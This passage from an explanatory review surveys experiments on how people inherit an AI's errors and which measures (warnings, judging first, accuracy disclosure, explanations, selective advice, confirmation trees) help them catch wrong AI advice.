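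Outside the laboratory, feedback on AI advice is more often like the feedback on the patients than that on the quiz. Jones and colleagues point out that people who act on financial, dietary or career advice wait a long time for the result, and that a failed job application has many possible causes besides a chatbot's suggestions. Some questions, such as how to handle a quarrel with a friend, never get a definite answer.

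## Do people repeat an AI's errors after it is gone?

When nobody corrects an AI's errors, its users may start to make them too. To test this, experimenters give participants an AI that always errs on one kind of case, then remove it partway through the experiment. If these participants keep making the error and people who never had the AI do not, the former users have learned the error and were not just deferring to the AI.

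### Pink and yellow cells

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. Half the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative, and the other half learned the reverse. Participants first practised on 12 samples and had to get at least five of the last six right.

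In the AI groups, a "positive" or "negative" label then appeared above each sample. The label was correct except on the 40/60 samples, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones and which the AI always labeled positive. These samples were harder than most, but people working alone got about 94% right. Unlike the doctors in the 60-patient task, these participants could check every label against the picture and a rule they had just learned.

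| Errors on the 40/60 samples | With the AI | Afterwards, alone | People without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (169 students) | 19% | No second phase | 6% |
| Experiment 2 (199 online participants) | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% |
| Experiment 3 (197 online participants) | 37% | 33% | 7% |

(For Experiment 1, the paper's text gives slightly higher figures than its table, 22% and 7%.)

In Experiment 2, participants classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 alone. Their errors on the 40/60 samples fell by about half once they worked alone, but they still made more than three times as many as people who had never used the AI.

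In Experiment 3, participants classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, with some starting with the AI and others without. Those who started with the AI made nearly as many errors after it was removed as they had made with it. Among those who started without it, the error rate rose from 7% to 37% when the AI was introduced, so first doing the task well alone did not protect them.

Vicente and Matute report no significant drop in errors when the AI was turned off in Experiment 3. That result depends on a strict correction for multiple comparisons; without it, the p-value would have been about 0.005. Errors probably did fall a little from their peak late in the AI phase, then stayed high.

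People varied widely around these averages. If everyone had repeated the AI's error with the same one-in-three chance, individual error rates over ten samples would have had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. It was actually 38, so some people must have repeated the error on most samples while many others rarely did.

Failing to notice the AI's mistakes cannot fully explain why people accepted them. In Experiment 3, 81% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed some mistakes. Even if the other 19% had accepted every wrong label, they would account for only about half of the 37% error rate. So some participants who noticed mistakes must also have accepted wrong labels, though perhaps before they noticed any.

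### Medical students

In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 86 first-year and third-year medical students, who they thought might feel more responsible for a diagnosis and so check the AI more carefully. Half used the AI, and with it they got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 1% in the control group. After the AI was removed, they got 26% wrong, and the control group stayed at 1%.

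The students' average age was under 20 and the task needed no medical knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about experienced doctors. It does show that people can adopt an AI's errors just from seeing its labels. The AI gave no reasons, and nobody told the students during either phase whether their answers were right.

### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

Users in these experiments were told nothing about the AI's accuracy, and its errors might have influenced them less if they had expected some. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. In the first, 175 students read that the AI helped doctors classify samples. One group also read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, and another that 80% were correct. The AI was actually wrong on ten of 60 samples, or 17%. The other two experiments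 used a more general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased.

| Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No information | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| General warning | 17% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3** | | |
| General warning | 32% | 15% |
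| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| General warning, but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute's Experiment 1 provides some evidence that giving people a figure for an AI's accuracy helps, but very little that the wording matters. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy. In the second half of the AI phase, the "20% wrong" group accepted significantly fewer wrong labels than the uninformed group, and the "80% correct" group did not. However, the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the "80% correct" group's advantage over the uninformed group would also have been significant if it had been the only comparison (p ≈ 0.015).

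The students' estimates of the AI's error rate also fit poorly with the idea that "80% correct" made people complacent. The "80% correct" group later estimated that the AI had been wrong 35% of the time, compared with 27% in the "20% wrong" group. The uninformed students came closest to the true rate, at 22%, yet they had followed the AI's errors most. They seem to have known roughly how often the AI was wrong but not to have used that knowledge when judging the samples it got wrong.

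Once the AI was off, the three groups no longer differed significantly, although their averages stayed in the same order.

The general warning gave mixed results. In Experiment 2, with 198 online participants, it lowered errors by similar amounts in both phases. Experiment 3 repeated the test with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI. This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Afterwards, unwarned users made significantly more errors than the group without AI, and warned users did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected them. But warned and unwarned users did not differ significantly, and warned users still made more errors than the group without AI, a difference that would have been significant if it had been the only comparison (p of about 0.04).

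The case for warnings is stronger when the three experiments are combined. When the published averages and standard deviations are pooled, with the "20% wrong" message counted as a warning, the error rate of warned participants was about 12 percentage points lower in the phase without AI (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 17) and about 11 points lower while the AI was on. This assumes that the different messages had similar effects. If they did, a warning removes more than half of the errors that people would otherwise carry over.

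In this task, people lost little by being suspicious, because they could classify nearly every sample correctly without help. Someone who depends on an AI for harder judgments could respond to the same warning by rejecting good advice.

### Hiring decisions without a visible rule

Anyone could see the right answers for the tissue samples, but an AI's bias is harder to spot when each recommendation is defensible and only the overall pattern is unfair, as can happen in recruitment. In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), people acted as hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times. They made 20 choices alone, then 20 with an AI assistant, then 20 alone again. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills.

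The assistant followed a script. When a man competed with a woman, it always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others. Half the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the outcome, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." The researchers matched the candidates so that the one the assistant recommended was always ahead on at least one score.

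Participants followed the assistant about 70% of the time. Of the 294 whose data the researchers kept, only eight reported noticing any systematic bias. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the assistant or how much they trusted it.

To measure what people carried over, Kuhl and Bush compared how often participants chose men before and after using the AI, counting only pairs with equal total scores. Participants who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had seen explanations shifted the other way. The difference between these patterns was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

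Kuhl and Bush had predicted a shift towards the AI's preference. They suggest that the explanations instead provoked reactance, a tendency to push back against perceived pressure. That would be surprising, since most participants hadn't noticed the bias, though the researchers allow that the rejection could be unconscious. The explanations may also have drawn sympathy to the rejected candidate, but nobody has tested either idea. Each explanation described how that candidate could have been chosen, so participants in the male-biased condition would have read repeatedly about women who narrowly missed out.

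The reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Only 130 participants saw tied candidates both before and after using the AI. Judging from the published spread of score differences, about one mixed pair in 12 was tied, so a typical person's "shift" is probably based on one or two choices in each phase. A few people choosing differently could change the pattern.

### A new rule, a habit or a reasonable inference?

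In the tissue task, the AI's labels fitted a simple but wrong rule that a sample is positive if at least 40% of its cells are dark. A participant who lowered her cutoff from 50% dark cells to about 35% would have agreed with the AI every time. She would then keep making its error without the AI, and would also call a sample with equal numbers of dark and light cells positive.

The second phase included such 50/50 samples, with no right answer and no AI label. Former AI users were more likely than people who had not used an AI by then to give them the label that the AI had wrongly given to the 40/60 samples. The figures were 58% against 43% and 74% against 53% in the 2023 experiments, and 76% against 39% among the medical students. No message in the warning experiments significantly reduced this tendency.

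Vicente and Matute also consider whether people had become inattentive while using the AI and needed time to take back control of the task. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because errors in Experiment 3 did not fade over the unaided phase. The mirror-image samples, with 60% dark cells, are another reason for doubt. These samples are about as hard, so inattentive people should have made more mistakes on them too. But former AI users made slightly fewer mistakes on them than people without AI, 2% against 3% in Experiment 2 and 1% against 4% in Experiment 3. A lower cutoff would produce this pattern, because it puts these samples further from the boundary.

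A lower cutoff might also explain an encouraging result from the medical students. Those who had used the AI later made slightly fewer errors than the control group on all samples except the 40/60 ones, which Vicente and colleagues interpret as a small gain in skill from its correct advice. But those samples include the mirror-image ones, where the same bias would favor the right answer, so it may account for some of the gain. The statistical test also seems to have treated each student's 15 answers as independent, which would make the small difference look more certain than it is.

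People can change their cutoff without changing their beliefs about the disease. The AI labeled 40 of the 60 samples "positive", so people may just have got used to giving that answer when unsure, which would produce the same errors. An experimenter could remove this habit by adding 20 clearly negative samples, making the two labels equally common. If former users still misclassified the 40/60 samples, they would have learned something about those samples in particular.

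The remaining possibility is that people had good reason to learn from the AI. Vicente and colleagues compare it to a mentor and note that people readily copy those they consider competent. The AI followed the taught rule on all the other samples, and someone judging proportions by eye might reasonably wonder whether she had misjudged a close case. Whether she should defer depends on how accurate she thinks she is. Suppose she believes the AI is right 78% of the time, as the uninformed students later estimated, and that she is right 94% of the time on these samples. If their errors are independent, she will be right in about 81% of their disagreements and should trust her own judgment. If she thinks she is right only 70% of the time, she should expect to be right in only about 40% of them and should follow the AI. Without feedback, she could not know which estimate of her own accuracy was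 correct.

Telling participants just before the second phase that the AI had been wrong about the 40/60 samples could separate inference from habit. People who made the error by inference should stop at once, whereas a habit should fade more slowly. Inference seems less likely in the hiring experiment, where almost nobody could describe the AI's pattern.

### How long the effect lasts

The 2023 paper says that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term", but its experiments tested them for only 25 or 40 more samples, in the same session. The warning experiments were equally short, and participants in the second and third finished the task in 13 or 14 minutes on average. The hiring experiment took about 28 minutes, also in one session. These results therefore cover only the minutes after people stop using an AI. Vicente and colleagues call for tests after a "washout period",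 a break long enough for short-lived effects to disappear.

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people can learn from an AI over longer periods. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Vicente and colleagues describe research by Shin and colleagues on the board game Go, where human players made better and more original moves after the program AlphaGo appeared. But Go players find out whether they win, so they can drop bad ideas they copied from a machine. Participants in the tissue task had no such chance. A delayed test would need to compare people who receive correct answers during the break with people who don't.

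## What helps people find and correct AI errors?

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes seems to reduce how many of those mistakes they copy. A hospital or court can also change what people do before they see the advice, what they see alongside it, what they record afterwards, or who makes the final decision. Any of these changes could lead people to reject more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice.

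### Judging the case before seeing the advice

One simple remedy is to ask people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) with 150 people in Spain, who judged three fictional criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

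Half the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the rating. For each judgment or changed rating, participants chose a high, medium or low probability of guilt.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct, AI wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgment correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |
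| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 14% | 20% |
| Correct answer when confirming or changing the wrong rating | 43% | 34% |

The top two rows compare people who had not yet seen the AI's rating with people who had. Seeing the rating moved people's judgments towards it, which improved them when the rating was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

The bottom row shows that judging first gave little lasting protection. In the group that judged first, 49 of 74 people had the right answer before they saw the wrong rating, and only 32 had it afterwards. Of the 42 who ended up wrong, only ten accepted the AI's rating and the other 32 chose "medium", so counting only acceptances would have missed most of the harm. Final accuracy was also similar in the two groups, at 43% for those who judged first and 37% for those who saw the AI's rating first, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

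The second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and nine cases, three of them with wrong AI ratings. The researchers dropped the more ambiguous statements and asked for judgments of guilt from 0 to 100. Wrong ratings again pulled judgments towards them. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who had not seen the AI's rating put guilt at 18 on average, and those who had seen it put guilt at 28. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 without the rating and 71 with it.

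Judging first made no detectable difference to how many people followed the AI. Of those who saw the AI's ratings first, 24.2% accepted at least one of the three wrong ratings, compared with 21.1% of those who judged first. About three in ten people in each group had the right answer in all three cases after confirming or changing the AI's rating. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the wrong ratings had again led people away from good first judgments. That is less certain here, because participants gave their own judgments on the 100-point scale but changed the AI's ratings using the three options. Someone who had put guilt at 30 could reasonably have chosen either "low" or "medium".

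The paper also suggests that correct advice helps less than it seems to, because it did not significantly change judgments of either the innocent or the guilty defendants in the second experiment. But the overall test found that correct ratings moved judgments in the right direction (p = 0.022), and the cases were so clear that judgments had little room to improve.

Other evidence also suggests that people sometimes make a good first judgment worse after seeing advice. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their own. Noti and Chen (2022) reanalysed the data in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* and found that people's first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's 36% of the time. In about a third of those cases, people made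 their estimate less accurate after seeing the algorithm's. Having people make their own estimate first still produced the most accurate human estimates in Green and Chen's experiment.

If a court stores the person's first judgment, someone else can also see later where the person and the AI disagreed. Agudo and colleagues recommend that people decide first, that the AI give a second opinion, and that an auditor or committee settle any disagreement.

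### Practising on the AI's mistakes

Another approach is to let people find some of a system's mistakes before they depend on it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a "debugging" exercise with 234 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each of ten reviews, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and then answered again. The AI was right on 80% of these reviews.

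Most participants then did the exercise with eight more reviews, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. They marked whether the AI's answer was right, corrected any highlighting that they thought was misleading, and saw what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback. Everyone then judged ten new reviews.

The exercise did not help people recognise the AI's wrong answers. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants rejected 64% of its wrong answers and 62% of its right ones before the exercise. Afterwards, they rejected 61% of the wrong ones and 70% of the right ones. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%.

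He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early on made participants too suspicious, and warn designers against giving users a bad first impression. But participants already underestimated the AI. On average, they thought it had been right on fewer than six of the first ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. An exercise in which it failed half the time was unlikely to correct that.

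The exercise may not have caused the decline. The researchers found no significant difference in the changes across the four conditions, including the control group. Participants may just have been tired, since they took an average of 51 minutes to complete a study meant to last 30.

Eight examples may also be too few to teach people what a system's errors look like. A stronger test would use an AI with one recognisable weakness, such as misjudging short reviews, and give people enough practice to learn it. If the training worked, they would reject more wrong answers about short reviews without rejecting more right answers about long ones.

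### Disclosing the AI's accuracy

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, examined whether people use an AI more sensibly when they know how often it is right. The 545 American participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. They guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each one and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, depending on the participant's group. Half the participants learned this number before deciding whether to switch.

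| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, score hidden | Switched, score shown | Change in accuracy, score hidden | Change in accuracy, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

People who were not told the score relied on all three AIs about equally. Those who were told it switched to the two weaker AIs less often than people who were not, and to the best one about as often. Disclosing the score therefore helped people match their reliance on each AI to its quality.

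Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's expectations. Participants who had not seen the score estimated on average that the AI had got about three of the five right, whichever AI they had. Participants therefore learned something new from the score only when the AI had done worse than that. This could also explain why telling people the AI's accuracy made no difference in the face-judging experiment by Kovach and colleagues, where the uninformed group's guess was already close to the true figure.

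The effect on accuracy is less certain than the effect on switching. With the worst AI, both groups finished with about a quarter of their answers right. The uninformed group fell to that level from about 31%, while the informed group was already there before anyone had mentioned an AI. People who start with more right answers can lose more of them by switching to a bad adviser's answers, so some of the apparent benefit of being informed may come from the difference in starting points. The evidence for a benefit is stronger with the AI that was right 40% of the time, where the informed group finished with significantly higher accuracy (44% against 38%).

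The score also described the same five transcripts that participants were judging. Outside the laboratory, published accuracy figures come from earlier tests, and He and colleagues point out that they can be a poor guide when a system is used on unfamiliar data. A program that was right on 90% of one hospital's scans might do much worse on images from another hospital's machine. Even with an up-to-date figure, a doctor would not know which of today's outputs is wrong.

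### Explaining each recommendation

An explanation of an individual output might help the user see where the AI went wrong. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues tested this in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (2024). In five experiments, 1,403 students and human resources employees judged whether 16 job applicants met the criteria for a post at a car company. Most participants received advice on every application, and three-quarters of the advice was right.

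People made the right decision 68% to 73% of the time without advice, depending on the experiment, 71% to 78% of the time with correct advice, and 56% to 63% of the time with wrong advice. In the two experiments that compared sources, employees with human resources experience did about as badly with wrong advice as students, and it made little difference whether the advice supposedly came from a colleague or an AI.

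The other three experiments added explanations. In two of them, a heatmap coloured the words in the applicant's CV that mattered most to the AI's recommendation. Participants had 60 seconds for each CV in one of these experiments and unlimited time in the other. The third used bar charts to show how fully the applicant met each criterion, with green bars for criteria fully met and red for the rest. The charts should have made some errors easy to catch, such as the AI calling an applicant unsuitable when every bar was green.

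Explanations did not reliably help people reject wrong advice, and overall performance was only one or two percentage points higher with them than without them. In the first heatmap experiment, the estimated odds of a right decision after wrong advice were 26% higher with an explanation than without one. When participants had unlimited time, the estimated odds were 25% lower with an explanation. Neither estimate was statistically significant. The charts made almost no difference.

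However, people who received wrong advice with a chart were more confident in their decisions than people who received it without one, and were no more accurate. A recruiter who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague to check the decision.

Reasons may still help in some cases, since the chatbot's arguments in the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues gave students something to check. A heatmap shows which words influenced the AI but gives a recruiter no argument to check. The charts were easier to check, but the recruiter's task was already to compare the CV with the criteria, which could be done without the charts. Participants received feedback on only two practice CVs, and explanations may be more useful to people who keep finding out whether the advice was right.

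### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

The remedies so far leave the person to work out when the AI is wrong. Noti and Chen gave part of that job to a second program. In their experiment, 1,096 online participants estimated, for each of 50 defendants, the risk that the defendant would violate the terms of their pretrial release. After each estimate, the second program decided whether to show the participant a risk algorithm's estimate. Participants could revise their own estimate only if they were shown the algorithm's.

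The researchers trained this program on 6,250 estimates people made in an earlier experiment. For each estimate, they knew whether the person or the algorithm had been closer to the truth, and the program learned to predict when the algorithm would be closer. It showed the algorithm's estimate 37% of the time.

Noti and Chen compared it with four other arrangements. One showed the advice in randomly chosen cases, one always showed it and one never did. The fourth used the defendants' actual outcomes to show advice only when it was better than the participant's own estimate, which no real system could match. The score in the table is one minus the square of the error, averaged over all estimates. For example, an estimate of 30% for someone who kept to the terms has an error of 0.3 and scores 0.91.

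| When people saw the advice | Share of advice shown that was better than their own estimate | Share of advice accepted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 0.719 |
| Always | 42% | 31% | 0.770 |
| At random | about 43% | 68% | 0.755 |
| When the program predicted it would help | about 66% | 74% | 0.781 |
| Only when it was in fact better | 100% | 72% | 0.825 |

(The 66% follows from the published figures on how often the program advised and how often it was right to do so.)

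Selective advice produced slightly better estimates than constant advice, though people still scored below the algorithm alone, at about 0.80. People were also much more willing to accept advice when they saw it only some of the time. The quality of the advice made little difference, since they accepted 68% of the advice shown at random and 72% of the advice that was always better than their own estimate. This isn't necessarily a failing, because which estimate was better depended on what the defendant later did, which nobody could know in advance. But it means the improvement came from the program's choice of cases, and people remained exposed to any bad advice it showed them.

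Selective advice also changed the kind of mistakes people made. They wrongly treated 23% of defendants who kept to the terms as likely violators, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of actual violators, compared with 42%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs needless detention against harm by people it releases.

The program also needed a record of outcomes, which the researchers had because they used only defendants whom courts had released. A hospital that learns the outcome only when its doctors follow the AI would have no such record to train a program on.

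### Following up cases at random

A hospital can collect that record by choosing some patients at random and finding out what happened to them, regardless of the AI's advice or the doctor's decision. If the AI classified a mole as benign and the doctor sent the patient home, a nurse could arrange another examination six months later.

The earlier biopsy example shows why the choice has to be random. The supervisor came to distrust a good machine because, in every 100 patients, she saw its 18 correct calls for a biopsy and its eight false alarms but none of its 72 correct decisions to send someone home. Suppose she instead follows up ten of the 100 patients at random, and the machine is right about nine of them. That result is about three times as likely with the better machine (right 90% of the time) as with the worse one (right 70% of the time).

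She should judge the machine on those ten patients alone. If she followed up one in ten of the patients it sent home and added them to the biopsies, she would count about 25 successes and eight false alarms, and the odds would still be about 12 to 1 against the better machine. This is because she would count every false alarm but only a tenth of the correct dismissals.

The doctors in the 60-patient task saw every outcome, but they needed help counting and comparing them. A running table of recoveries by label and treatment could have given them the counts. In the experiment with the useless drug, the average doctor's table would have shown four recovery rates, all close to 70%, so she could have seen that neither the drug nor the label made a difference.

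The average doctor left only six or seven highly sensitive patients untreated, so a table of results would have given her few untreated patients to compare with the treated ones. If a coin toss had decided who received the drug, about 15 would have gone untreated. On the assumptions used earlier, the evidence that the drug did nothing for highly sensitive patients, as opposed to raising their recovery by 50 percentage points, would have grown from about 44 to 1 to about 6,000 to 1. Clinical trials assign unproven drugs this way. But if the drug does work, half the patients go without it, so a hospital could justify the coin toss only while the benefit was in real doubt.

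None of the four experiments with false patient labels tested random assignment or a running table, so it is unknown whether either would have corrected the doctors' beliefs. Researchers could run a simple test by giving half the participants the table and leaving the rest of the task unchanged. If those who saw it still rated the drug higher for highly sensitive patients, poor memory was not the main problem.

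### Asking a second person instead of giving advice

An organisation can also stop using the AI as an adviser. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues propose doing this with a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides only if the first two disagree.

The tree was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally well in two, and worse in three. The three worse results all came from a task with fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone did little better than chance and so were poor at breaking ties.

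These results come from a simulation of the tree, in which Berger and colleagues paired up people who had judged the same cases without AI. The simulated tie-breakers therefore did not know that anyone had disagreed. A senior doctor settling a dispute in a hospital would know, and might look harder at the case or be more inclined to support a colleague.

If everyone's errors are independent, and *h* and *a* are the accuracy of the people and the AI, the tree's accuracy is:

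accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it. With the X-ray program that was right 90% of the time and doctors who were right 70% of the time, the tree gets about 87 of 100 X-rays right, which is much better than a doctor alone but worse than accepting every output. It corrects about five of the program's ten errors but overturns about eight of the program's 90 correct readings, and it needs a second doctor for 34 of the 100 X-rays.

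The tie-breaker's accuracy matters a great deal. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate third of people gained 17 points over ordinary advice when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, everyone did slightly worse than with ordinary advice. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors make the first judgment and keep its best diagnosticians for disagreements.

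When the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, no second person is consulted and the error stands. This is a serious weakness if people and AI systems tend to fail on the same difficult cases. The tree would also be of little help to the doctors in the 60-patient task, because a second doctor who saw the same label and disease name would know no more than the first.

### Better discrimination or just a change in trust?

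The published figures for three of these interventions are enough to measure how well people tell wrong advice from right (d′) separately from how readily they reject advice in general. The top row of the table, for the personnel experiments, uses the first heatmap study and compares people who saw advice with people who did not. The decisions of those who saw no advice would have conflicted with the wrong advice 71% of the time and with the right advice 29% of the time. The other two rows count only cases in which the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, so their d′ values can't be compared with those in the top row.

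| Change | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing AI advice on CVs (Cecil and colleagues) | 71% → 61% | 29% → 22% | 1.1 → 1.1 |
| Debugging exercise (He and colleagues) | 64% → 61% | 62% → 70% | 0.1 → −0.2 |
| Tie-breaker instead of adviser (Berger and colleagues) | 80% → 47% | 66% → 29% | 0.4 → 0.5 |

These are rough calculations from group averages, but people's ability to tell when the AI was right or wrong barely improved in any row. The advice on CVs made people more willing to agree with the AI. After the debugging exercise, people were more willing to overrule the AI when it was right. The confirmation tree was more accurate mainly because the AI was usually right and tie-breakers sided with it far more often than people who received advice did.

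Disclosing an AI's accuracy helps people decide how much to trust it, which is useful when they expect too much of it, but it doesn't show them which outputs are wrong. With selective advice, the program separates better advice from worse, so the people receiving it don't do this themselves. In the experiments where people judged first, they were no better at resisting the AI's errors in their final answers.

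The chatbot's arguments in the quiz produced the clearest improvement in people's own ability to tell true claims from false ones, but they also made students more willing to accept the chatbot's false claims.
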